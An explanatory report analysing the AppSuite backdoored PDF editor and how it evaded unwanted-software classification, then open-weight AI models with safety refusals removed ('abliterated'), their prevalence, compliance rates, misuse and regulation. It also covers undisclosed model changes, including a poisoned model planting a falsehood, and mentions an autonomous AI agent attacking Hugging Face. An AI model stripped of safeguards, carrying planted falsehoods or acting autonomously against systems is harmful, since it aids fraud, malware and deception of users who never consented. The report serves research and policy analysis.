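| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May | VirusTotal received its first copy of the program |
| 26 June | The operators began a campaign of websites and Google ads |
| 21 August | Their server told installed copies to start stealing |
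| 25 August | They released a version without the malicious code |
| 26 August | VirusTotal received S3-Forge, apparently their next program |

The wait from 26 June to 21 August lasted 56 days. A typical Google ad campaign runs for about 60 days, so Truesec suspects that the operators let the ads finish bringing in users before revealing themselves. That is plausible, but the similar length is the only evidence for it.

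The program may have done harm during the quiet weeks. CyberProof, a security company, saw it affect several organizations from mid-May. According to Expel, another security company, the operators typically used their backdoors to install other software for a commission per install. They therefore used the same tools for a pay-per-install business and for password theft, although PUPs and malware had appeared to spread mostly separately in earlier data.

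Nobody has a full count of the victims. Hahn and Sorita, two analysts at G DATA, reported 28,689 download attempts in a single week in late August, but a download attempt doesn't necessarily lead to an infection. Shetty reported in *TamperedChef serves bad ads, with infostealers as the main course* that Sophos had found more than 300 affected computers at over 100 of its customers by 3 September.

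### What the hidden code could do

The makers had scrambled the program's main script to hide how it worked. After unscrambling it, Hahn and Sorita counted 3,661 lines, of which 17 opened the PDF editor. Most of the rest served the backdoor and adware functions, which worked roughly like this:

1. The program registers with the operators' server and receives an ID for that computer.
2. It creates two scheduled tasks. One waits for a day and two minutes, and the other contacts the server repeatedly.
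3. When the delayed task runs, the server supplies settings and commands for the program to carry out.
4. Through the repeating task, the server can read, change or delete files, edit the Windows registry and download more software.
5. If the server asks for it, the program collects browser data, including saved passwords and cookies.

The low line count is weak evidence by itself, because the "editor" was a browser window showing a page on AppSuite's website, and any program that only opens a web page needs very few lines. The third step is much stronger evidence, because the server sent the commands, so the operators could make the program do almost anything without releasing a new version.

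They probably had this power well before August. The copy that Hahn and Sorita analyzed identified itself as version 1.0.28. *The history of AppSuite* (Walton, 2025) lists a copy of version 1.0.29 that VirusTotal received on 16 July, five weeks before the theft began. If so, only the program's orders changed on 21 August. Until that day, a vendor could reasonably have called AppSuite a PUP based on what it had done so far, though its abilities would already have been grounds to call it malware. Microsoft's criteria, for example, already counted any backdoor as malware, so vendors needed a closer look at the code more than a new definition.

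### How it passed the usual tests

An analyst who installed AppSuite in July and worked through a typical list of PUP criteria would have found little to object to:

| Test | What the analyst would have seen | What the test missed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user agree? | A license dialog with an "Accept" button | The user couldn't know what the server would later order |
| Does it do what it promises? | A working PDF editor | Nearly all the code did something else |
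| Is the publisher identifiable? | A valid digital signature | The companies behind it had almost no public presence |
| Can the user remove it? | A working uninstaller | Anything else the operators had installed could remain |

Security vendors had spent years demanding license dialogs from software makers. This one helped the operators by making the program look legitimate, and Steppe noted that it also hindered some automated sandboxes, the isolated systems in which security companies run suspicious files. A sandbox that doesn't click "Accept" can't record the rest of the installation.

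Related programs used their license text as protection. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, quoted a warning in the terms of one called CrystalPDF that its "Additional Services" might change the browser's new tab settings. The maker of the weather program could have used the same wording. The warning lets a vendor argue that users consented, but it doesn't mention the remote commands.

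The signatures were valid because the operators had registered real companies and bought certificates in the companies' names. This also matters for research, because Kotzias and colleagues counted signed, flagged Windows files as PUPs, and that rule would have included AppSuite.

The uninstaller did remove the backdoor's files and its two scheduled tasks. Hahn and Sorita still advised people to erase the disk and reinstall Windows if those tasks had run. The program sometimes created further tasks, and anyone with remote control of a computer could have added other malware that the uninstaller was not designed to remove. Testing the uninstaller is therefore enough only if the program's maker put nothing else on the computer.

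### A verdict the makers could dispute

The makers appealed against G DATA's PUP verdict as a false positive. Hahn and Sorita think they hoped the analysts would watch the program run but fail to read its scrambled code. The program's uninstaller worked, probably because a broken one would have spoiled the appeal. Other malware operators, posing as ordinary software publishers, had also challenged G DATA's verdicts in the preceding weeks.

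Such an appeal has some chance of success because vendors' rules about conduct allow a maker to fix its program and ask for another review, whereas a finding that the program contains a backdoor is much harder to negotiate. AppSuite's makers could point to the license, the signature and the uninstaller, and a reviewer rechecking the same list would have had to agree on each item.

The "clean" release of 25 August exploited the same weakness. Steppe found that the malicious code was gone and the rest was no longer scrambled, but the program still connected to the operators' servers. A reviewer who tested only this version might have lifted the verdict. That makes sense when a company has repaired its uninstaller, but removing malicious code doesn't restore trust in a company that was using its access to computers to steal passwords four days earlier.

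Hahn and Sorita objected to the label, arguing that "potentially unwanted" implies that some people want the program. AppSuite did include a functioning editor, but, they asked, "who would knowingly trade that for a backdoor?" They are right about what the label implies, since users may disagree about whether they want an ordinary PUP, but few who knew about the backdoor would have wanted AppSuite. A PUP verdict from other vendors was still more useful than a clean one, and it may have accurately described what they had seen. Their mistake was to keep it after G DATA had announced what the code could do.

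The label also affected how closely analysts examined the software. AppSuite added itself to the list of programs that start with Windows, which a monitoring tool can easily detect. But Truesec explained that ordinary PUPs do this so often that an alert for each one would overwhelm analysts with unimportant alerts. Walton described a similar effect with Web Companion, a Lavasoft product that the same operators had been installing for years. Its installer ran a command that analysts would normally treat as highly suspicious, but they accepted the command because they recognized Web Companion as standard adware.

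By August 2026, attackers were using real adware to disguise a backdoor. Securelist's *ValleyRAT masquerading as adware* describes an installer for QN Wallpaper, a Chinese desktop program that shows ads. The attackers kept the program's genuine signed file and put a malicious library beside it for that file to load. Securelist suggested that they chose adware partly because its users often tell their antivirus product to ignore it. The main allowance made for PUPs is that users can keep the ones they like, and here it would have let in a backdoor. The Hacker News' *ValleyRAT Backdoor Hides in Signed Adware That Users Add to Antivirus Exclusions* (2026) pointed out that the account is based on one installer from one customer, so it's not clear how often the trick has worked.

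### How many programs were like it

Unit 42 tracked over 4,000 samples of software similar to AppSuite, in 100 variants and with 81 organizations named as signers. The number of variants is a better guide to how many different programs there were, because the operators rebuilt their files at intervals of a week to a month and each rebuild counts as a new sample. Unit 42 divided most of the activity into three clusters, which it believes are separate groups. It also complained that defenders often dismissed such programs as PUPs.

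It also argued in those defenders' favor that adware and malware can be so alike that nobody can tell them apart by examining the files, and that the difference becomes clear only after misuse. That is true of intent, since one of the three clusters seems to belong to an advertising business and Unit 42 could not work out what its operators wanted. But it is less true of capability. The same cluster's programs contained remote access tools that no PDF editor or adware needs. Hahn and Sorita identified AppSuite's backdoor by reading the code, whereas waiting for misuse would have meant waiting until passwords were stolen.

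### The link to OneStart

OneStart is a web browser that often arrives with other software or through ads for PDF tools, and vendors have mostly treated it as a PUP. It matters whether AppSuite's operators also made OneStart, because whoever controls a program's automatic updates can use them to make it harmful.

In August 2025 Hahn and Sorita could neither confirm nor rule out a connection between AppSuite and OneStart, since the two programs had different code. Truesec reported that copies of OneStart had contacted the same servers as AppSuite's malware. Walton found overlaps in certificates and version numbering and concluded with high confidence that one team distributed both.

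G DATA's *AppSuite, OneStart & ManualFinder* (September 2025) reports the most direct test. The analysts took a request that AppSuite normally sends to its own server, sent it to a OneStart address instead, and got the expected answer. They did the same with ManualFinder, a related program, and again got a valid reply. G DATA concluded that the same people were behind all three. The test proves that the programs shared a working server system. It doesn't quite prove common ownership, because a contractor could run one system for several clients, but together with the certificates it makes a single team the most likely explanation.

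G DATA found that OneStart's current browser extension watched for visits to a travel site to show offers, and that older versions had silently installed another company's shopping extension. Those are typical reasons to classify a program as unwanted software. Shetty listed OneStart as a PUA among Sophos's detections, while G DATA gave it malware names. The malware verdict seems better to me given the risk, because the operators had already used a remote command to turn one mild-looking program into a password stealer.

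According to Walton, TamperedChef began as a joke name for a recipe program that received secret instructions through hidden characters in its recipes, and people then applied the name to AppSuite by accident. Walton sees no connection between the two programs, but Unit 42 places a company that signed the recipe program in the same cluster as AppSuite's signers.

### What could have caught it earlier

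ANY.RUN (2025), a sandbox service, labelled AppSuite's installer "Malicious activity" on 13 June, two weeks before the ads began. Sandboxes also flag a lot of legitimate software, so the verdict may not count as a missed warning.

PDFgear, another free PDF editor, is an example. A different sandbox had flagged eight of its behaviors, including its automatic updates, and its maker hired the security firm Cure53 to review them. *Pentest-Report PDFgear Desktop App & Codebase 02.-03.2026* (Heiderich, Steinauer and Crawford, 2026) found nothing malicious. The updater asked the user before downloading a new version and triggered the normal Windows prompt for administrator rights. But the company supplied only excerpts of its code, and the reviewers couldn't confirm that they matched the finished program. The reviewers also found that PDFgear forged the Windows record of the user's chosen PDF program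 to make itself the default without asking. That would probably make it unwanted software under Microsoft's rule against bypassing consent dialogs, so an apparently honest editor could fail a consent test that AppSuite passed.

The PDFgear case also shows why remote control is hard to use as a warning sign. Any automatic updater lets a developer put new code on a computer, which is nearly as much power as AppSuite's operators had. A more useful test is whether the program's purpose explains the kind of control. An updater delivers a complete new version, which outsiders can download and examine. AppSuite accepted individual commands, which the server could have varied from one computer to the next, and the functions that fetched them had names such as "fullupdate" and "backupupdate". A PDF editor has no need for any of this, and an analyst can object to it without knowing what the operators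 intend.

Delayed activation is a weaker sign on its own, because legitimate programs also wait before checking for updates. Some pay-per-install advertisers delayed their adware by 20 days. An analyst can get past a timer by changing the computer's clock, but a delay that depends on the server is harder to defeat, as the October 2026 case of QuartzLine, a signed PDF viewer with a backdoor, showed. Rogue Authority's *A signed PDF viewer that quietly takes orders* (2026) reported that public sandboxes had scored QuartzLine as low risk or clean. In the four sandbox sessions where the analysis could decrypt the traffic, the server had sent no commands. Only the program's code showed that the server could have ordered it to run any Windows command. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 carried out that analysis as an agent. If such agents greatly reduce the work of reading scrambled code, vendors will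 be able to check many more programs for capabilities they haven't yet used.

Shared publishers were the earliest warning sign. Walton traced 26 certificates to AppSuite's operators over seven years. When issuers revoked several of them, the operators got new ones under other company names. Three of the Malaysian companies on Walton's list, including two that signed AppSuite, gave Skudai as their town. An analyst could have noticed these links before 21 August, although a shared town proves little without the other evidence. This method may stop working, because Unit 42 has seen these groups begin to release unsigned programs.

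Each of these signs would also catch some honest developers. In its March 2025 test, AV-Comparatives counted between 3 and 65 false alarms per product on clean software. G DATA had 3, tied for the fewest, so its stricter view of AppSuite didn't come from a habit of flagging clean software.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 free utilities contain a backdoor like AppSuite's. A rule that catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest programs would produce 9 correct warnings and about 200 false ones. If a vendor also required a second, independent sign with the same accuracy, it would still catch about 8 and would wrongly flag only about 4. Real signs are less independent, because a small honest developer may well have both an unusual updater and an obscure company name. Still, combining signs is a sensible way to choose which programs' code to read in full, and that reading can then settle the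 verdict.

Even a correct verdict on the developer can go out of date. IntelFusions' *Hackers poisoned Q-Dir and DesktopOK downloads with a RAT* (November 2026) reported that attackers had replaced some installers for two legitimate Windows utilities on the developer's website. Existing copies also received malware through automatic updates. The altered installers ran a genuine, signed copy of the program, so users saw nothing wrong. The South Korean company AhnLab found that the files did not match the hashes, or digital fingerprints, posted by the developer on the download page. Anyone could have made that comparison, but few people check a hash before installing a free utility, and hardly anyone checks one for an automatic update.

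## AI models with safety behavior openly removed

People who publish AI models with safety behavior removed usually advertise the change, often in the model's name, whereas AppSuite's makers hid what their program could do. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba train their open-weight models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a phishing email. Further training or edits to the weights can weaken those refusals. Anyone can then upload the result to a model hub as "uncensored", "unrestricted" or "abliterated" (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"). Hugging Face has hosted such models since at least 2023, according to the forum post *What does abliteration actually cost*.

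### How many there are

Published counts differ mainly because researchers counted different things. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". The search terms also included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that people built for interactive fiction without changing their refusal behavior.

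In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models back to the models and training data they derive from. They counted any model without safeguards, even if it never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary model that its developer released without moderation. Their download figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people download models whose refusals somebody removed.

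10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates new derivatives from compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. An AI model sorted them, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments, so these figures are also estimates.

Three counts from 2026 rely on how models are labeled. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted models described as abliterated. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also included models with either of two other labels. ThreatDown, Malwarebytes' business security brand, also used more than one label and gave "abliterated" and "uncensored" as examples.

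| Source | Date | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models without safeguards, whether removed or never added | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories (model pages) that matched search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | New derivatives | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of derivatives | 8,164 |
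| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models described as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three labels | Over 6,500 |
| ThreatDown | Mid-2026 | Models that publishers labeled themselves | Over 6,000 |

All of these counts are small compared with the total number of models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models there at the time. But the number is growing quickly. Michigan Public reported about 600 for 2024. 10a Labs found that publishers released about 89 new derivatives a month through October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a free program had automated the work.

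Download totals are harder to interpret because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and a program that fetches a model afresh on each rented server adds to the total every time. The repositories Sokhansanj studied had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular original model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ThreatDown later counted 22 million in 30 days. If ThreatDown's count is comparable to Sokhansanj's, that is about half the earlier all-time total.

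The top five accounts supplied over 60% of downloads, according to the results section of Sokhansanj's study. The abstract incorrectly gives this as the share of the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts.

The derivatives come from the most popular open models. Meta's Llama was the base of about half the repositories in Sokhansanj's data, but the share based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 17% of those created before March 2025 to 32% of those created later. In the 10a Labs data, which run six months longer, Llama and Qwen each work out at roughly 30%. 10a Labs attributes Qwen's rise to its availability rather than to any preference for Chinese models. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on many home computers, made up 41% of the total.

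### What the change does to a model

Sokhansanj gave 50 requests to 20 derivatives and five original models. On average, the derivatives complied with 80.0% of the requests and the originals with 19.2%. "Uncensored" therefore describes a strong tendency to comply rather than total compliance. One of the original models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests.

Some of the 50 requests tested Chinese rules on political speech, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people would want a model to write that poem, so not all of the increase is dangerous. But compliance with the group of harmful instructions that included writing a phishing script also rose, from almost nothing to more than 75%.

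Lin and colleagues found a smaller difference using other requests and a cruder measure. The derivatives complied with 69% of requests, and the models with safeguards complied with 23%. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of 227 typical refusal phrases. A rambling answer that didn't address the request would therefore count as compliance, so they also had two AI models score the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The derivatives averaged above 4 and the models with safeguards below 2.

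*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared models before and after its researchers removed the safeguards, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the removal. Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. Scores on a test of hazardous biological knowledge hardly changed after the removal but rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model to about 85% for the largest.

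This suggests that removing refusals gives users access to what a model already knows without teaching it anything dangerous, so a derivative of a weak model may comply with every request and still be of little help to a criminal. It also means the same label becomes more worrying as base models improve. Stokel-Walker cites tests by the AI company Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its restrictions were removed.

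Researchers disagree about whether a derivative is otherwise as good as its original. Sokhansanj concluded that modified models perform about as well on harmless tasks, but the study tested only unsafe requests, so that conclusion rests on earlier research. In the study's own tests, 2.6% of the derivatives' answers were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the originals produced no errors. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point warns that removing safety behavior can measurably degrade a model and that the results are uncertain for the most capable models. It also warns that a derivative may behave quite differently from its original. Both findings could be right, because a test of biological facts would not show whether a model had become worse at following long instructions.

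### What the person downloading is told

huihui-ai's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated* is a fairly typical example of a clearly labeled derivative. The publisher, huihui-ai, is among the most prolific, with 192 originals in the 10a Labs data. The model's name includes both the base model and the change. Its card links to the original and calls the derivative "an uncensored version", made by a "crude, proof-of-concept" process. It warns that the model "has not undergone rigorous safety optimization" and disclaims responsibility for the consequences. Visitors must log in and review conditions before they can get the files.

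Other publishers disclose less. In the 10a Labs data, 21% of new derivatives came with no indication of how they had been modified, and 6.3% of all repositories had no traceable base model, mostly because somebody had repackaged a renamed model without naming the original base model. Lin and colleagues describe a model whose card did not mention safeguards, and they worked out from its listed training data that it had none. When they sorted models by searching their descriptions for words such as "uncensored", they got only 74% right.

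The label-based counts also can't measure how common honest labeling is, because a search for "uncensored" finds only models whose publishers used that word. A derivative with an ordinary name and a model card that doesn't mention the removed safety behavior would be missing from most of the table above.

Hugging Face has its own warning tag, "not-for-all-audiences". According to Hugging Face, a visitor to a tagged repository sees a popup and must click "View Content" to continue, but users can turn the popup off in their settings. Lin and colleagues found the tag on only 16.5% of the models they identified. The tag works more like the age notice on a film, although they treated it as a sign that Hugging Face had found a violation of its content policy. The tag contains no information about refusals, and a program that downloads the files directly probably never displays it.

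License terms are another form of disclosure, and people ignore them about as readily as they ignore EULAs. Lin and colleagues found that applications violated the licenses of at least 25.5% of the open models they used. A license can't prevent a forbidden use once someone has the weights on their computer.

### The five questions for a labeled derivative

Suppose a novelist downloads huihui-ai's model because the original won't write a convincing poisoner. The usual questions give these answers:

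| Question | Answer for the novelist |
|---|---|
| Did the user agree? | Yes. She looked for an uncensored model, logged in and accepted the conditions |
| Did anyone tell her what it does? | Yes, in the name and on the card, though not how often it still refuses or what else changed |
| What else came with it? | No other program |
| Can she control it? | Yes. It runs only when she starts it, on her own machine |
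| Can she remove it? | Yes, by deleting the files |

She gave better consent than the user of the weather program, because she had to search for the one feature anyone might object to. The disclosure is incomplete, but the gaps concern the model's quality. A vendor that flagged the model because its card lacked a refusal rate would have to flag most ordinary models for similar omissions.

Removing a model's refusals does resemble bundling in one respect. The novelist wanted a model that would discuss poisons in fiction, and she got one that is also more likely to write phishing emails if asked. The alteration removed both the refusals she disliked and those she never thought about, much as one click on "Express Install" accepted eight programs. But the model card includes this information, and the added compliance has no effect unless she makes such a request.

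So the labeled derivative meets the consent and disclosure criteria and has no serious failure on the others, like a password cracker that its owner installed on purpose. Any remaining objection has to be based on the model's effects on other people, either the targets of what the user does with it or later users who never saw the model card.

### Users who never see the card

huihui-ai's conditions protect only people who get the model from huihui-ai's page. The card itself refers readers to a copy on another registry, which they can start with a single command, apparently without accepting the conditions on the first site. Other people have made about 1,800 compressed copies of huihui-ai's models, according to 10a Labs. Whether each copy still carries the warning depends on whoever uploaded it.

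The more important gap in consent arises when a developer builds a program on the model. Suppose a small company makes a tool that summarizes letters, and uses a compressed version of the model because it was free and never refused a document. The company read the model card, but its customers see only a box for uploading letters and may assume that the model behind it has ordinary safeguards. The company's consent does not protect a customer who types a question about suicide into that box.

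10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Uncensored chatbots made up 37%, and their users presumably know what they are getting. Another 16%, or about 260, processed documents, and few users of such tools would think to ask about refusals. At least 110 applications mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a model through a bot without installing anything. 10a Labs didn't examine what these programs tell their users, so it isn't known how many people unknowingly use a model with its safety behavior removed.

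An application's users can give informed consent more easily than the targets of a crime can. The developer can state in the application which model it uses and that the model rarely refuses requests. Criteria for stalkerware require a similar notice to the person who didn't install the software. A model card isn't enough, because the application's users have no reason to visit the hub.

### What people use them for

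Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is one of the strongest legitimate uses for these models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, said police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack. Researchers who study how refusals work also need models with and without refusal behavior.

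A more common complaint is over-refusal, when a model declines a harmless or useful request because it resembles a harmful one. Fortune (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July with "tens of thousands of automated actions", and that the guardrails of American models hindered the company's defenders, who turned to a Chinese open model instead. The case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct honest work, but weaker evidence for removing them all, since the defenders could also have used an unaltered model with fewer restrictions or asked a developer for special access.

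Companies now sell to people with this complaint. Gizmodo described a Palo Alto startup that offers a GLM-5.3-based model without many of the usual safeguards and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Venice.ai commissioned a derivative of a Mistral model and reported that the derivative refused only 2.2% of requests. According to 10a Labs, hobbyists then made 73 repackaged versions of it.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, compares a model to a search engine and objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. He told Michigan Public that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. His worry about concentrated power is reasonable, but unlike a search engine, which finds pages that somebody has already written, a model can write a new phishing email for each victim and correct an attack program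 that fails.

Unlike a search engine, some derivatives also respond to a plan for violence with cheerful encouragement, and Hunter feared how this would affect a person with no other social contact. Such a user has consented to using the model but may be unable to judge what months of encouragement will do to them.

There is direct evidence of misuse, but nobody can measure its extent because the models run on private computers. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers to replace paid criminal chatbots with free models. They also found applications for sexual role-play, some of it involving children.

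10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications it examined, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the other 75% ambiguous. These percentages count programs on GitHub and don't measure how people use them. One popular fraud tool could do more harm than a hundred abandoned ones. The ambiguous group may include both a novelist's writing aid and a criminal's general-purpose chatbot.

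The harm that a published derivative adds also depends on what criminals would do without it. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, acknowledged to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but considered that quite different from offering the result to everyone. The GitHub data support his view. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new derivatives, and 10a Labs found that it coincided with the spread of easy-to-run copies. Convenience apparently matters even to people who can write software, so it probably matters more to people who lack that skill.

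### What the hub prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker explains that the policy doesn't treat the removal of refusals as proof of such a design, but Lin and colleagues describe uploading models without refusals as a violation in itself. Thousands of openly labeled derivatives remain available on the hub, which fits Stokel-Walker's narrower reading.

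In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same publisher kept another GLM-5.3 derivative on the hub, with access conditions and without the hacking claim in its name. Marketing doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because other publishers' models with similar claims also stayed up, including one whose creators said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one.

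A rule about what a model is "designed" for depends on intent, as some definitions of malware do. The hub has to infer that intent from what the publisher writes. Removing models for their descriptions would therefore penalize the most informative descriptions and give publishers a reason to be vague. By contrast, a rule that forces adware makers to disclose more benefits buyers.

Testing each model's behavior would avoid that problem but create others. Gorwa and Veale (2023) argue in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that models are unusually difficult for a platform to govern because they can both "contain" content and serve as open-ended tools. A moderator can look at an uploaded picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but a model produces a phishing email only when someone asks for one, and the same model may also be used for harmless tasks such as translating recipes.

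Hugging Face may also restrict models case by case even when they don't clearly fall into a prohibited category, and its policy sets no criteria or notice requirements for doing so, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Developers face a similar problem with Microsoft, which reserves the right to reclassify software without notice. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, Hugging Face named consent as a central value, meaning consent to what users see and to how a person's identity appears. This protects people who appear in fake images but doesn't provide a test for a general model that might later help deceive a stranger.

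Taking a model down has a limited effect. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms. 10a Labs argues that acting against the accounts that repackage models would have a wider effect than acting against the original publishers, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't count how many of the 936 models became unavailable, which would have helped test its argument. Another of the three accounts mostly converts ordinary models, so removing it would also remove thousands of files unrelated to refusals.

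### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. European Commission guidelines (2025) cover when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As a rule of thumb, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

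A modifier often won't know that figure. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the modifier should then use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the lower of the two fallback thresholds for becoming a provider, which is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which about an hour on a consumer graphics card was enough to remove them from an older Llama model. If the card performed 10¹⁴ operations a second, it did 3.6 × 10¹⁷ in that hour, and the threshold is more than 90,000 times as high. A person who removed every refusal from a Llama model would therefore almost certainly not become a provider, though a company that trained the same model extensively on medical texts might.

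The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that not every modification should count as a new model and that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. This spares the many people who adapt models for harmless reasons. But the threshold measures computation, and a modification that takes little computation can have a large effect on safety. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals of a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computation it took. CMS's description of the threshold as indicative leaves room for that argument. The FAQ leaves less room, because it says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third threshold.

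### Proposals for a middle class

Neither 10a Labs nor Sokhansanj proposes a class for models like the one for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs), so the comparison is this report's own. Parts of such a class already exist under other names. Hugging Face can leave a model alone, add a warning or remove it, and a publisher can require visitors to accept conditions. Together, these options resemble F-Secure's range of responses to software. The "ambiguous" group in the 10a Labs data is also close to the older idea of grayware, but 10a Labs applied "ambiguous" to applications, whose purpose is easier to see than a model's.

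Most existing proposals try to change the models or the demand for them. One is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Michigan Public reported that early research on biological weapons found this could reduce harmful answers. That fits the evidence that removing safety behavior only exposes what a model already knows. However, filtering would also make the model less useful to some biologists.

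Sokhansanj suggests models that adapt to the values of a community or an individual, so that people don't feel driven to use a fully uncensored one. The novelist could then get help writing her poisoner from a model that won't write phishing emails. This would not satisfy Weidmann, who objects to companies setting the limits at all, and it would not stop people who want phishing emails from turning to uncensored models.

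## AI models whose changed behavior is not disclosed

Someone who downloads a model with "uncensored" in its name knows that the publisher removed refusals. Other derivatives have changes that their names don't indicate. Perplexity announced what it had changed in R1 1776. Cursor left out whose model it had built Composer 2 on. Mithril Security planted a falsehood in PoisonGPT and published the model without disclosing the change.

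### R1 1776 and the censorship that came back

DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 refused questions on topics censored in China or answered them with Communist Party messaging. In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 and published the result as R1 1776. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, describes how Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

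Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, openly states that the company retrained DeepSeek R1 "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship". It reports a test on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, scored by people and AI models, and says that math and reasoning were as good as before. It also calls the new answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", which is harder to check. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* noted that the company hadn't disclosed exactly where those answers came from, so although users knew which subjects Perplexity had changed, they didn't know whose account of them they were getting.

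The announcement was also untrue of a compressed version of the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 at full precision and after compression to 8 bits per number. The compressed version refused ten groups of topics sensitive in China, none of which the full version refused. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full version described the protests, while the compressed one replied that it could not answer.

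Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to developers who paid for online access to the model. One of its engineers confirmed this to the researchers, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The version those customers used still had much of the censorship that the company had advertised removing, though nobody had meant to deceive them.

I think the paper's search method deserves less credit than the introduction suggests for finding censorship that Perplexity's fixed list of questions had missed. The full-precision model did answer questions on the ten groups of topics, so Perplexity's test may have been accurate for the version it tested. Putting the same 1,000 questions to the compressed version would probably have exposed the censorship.

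### Composer 2 and the missing name

Cursor is a programming tool made by the American company Anysphere. In March 2026 Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for writing code, and described it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The company didn't mention in the announcement that it had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

That came out after a few hours. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a server on their own computer and found that the name of the model it requested contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did so again.

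Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). He said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of that training, first further general training to improve the model's knowledge of code, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. Cofounder Aman Sanger called it a mistake not to have named the base from the start.

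In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an "authorized commercial partnership" with a hosting firm. But a user in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted a clause in Kimi's license that requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi's name prominently. VentureBeat thought that Cursor may have breached the license. Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the clause, and a separate agreement could have waived it.

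Cursor has since been more open about its base models. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked the team behind it. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Cursor* that Composer 2.5, released in May, used the same base.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened to GIMP. SourceForge distributed an altered package under the original developers' name, while Cursor put its own name on an altered version of someone else's model. The people with a grievance also differ, since Moonshot was content, but a customer whose contracts rule out Chinese technology may have bought something it would have refused. The omission may have made no difference to a customer without that restriction.

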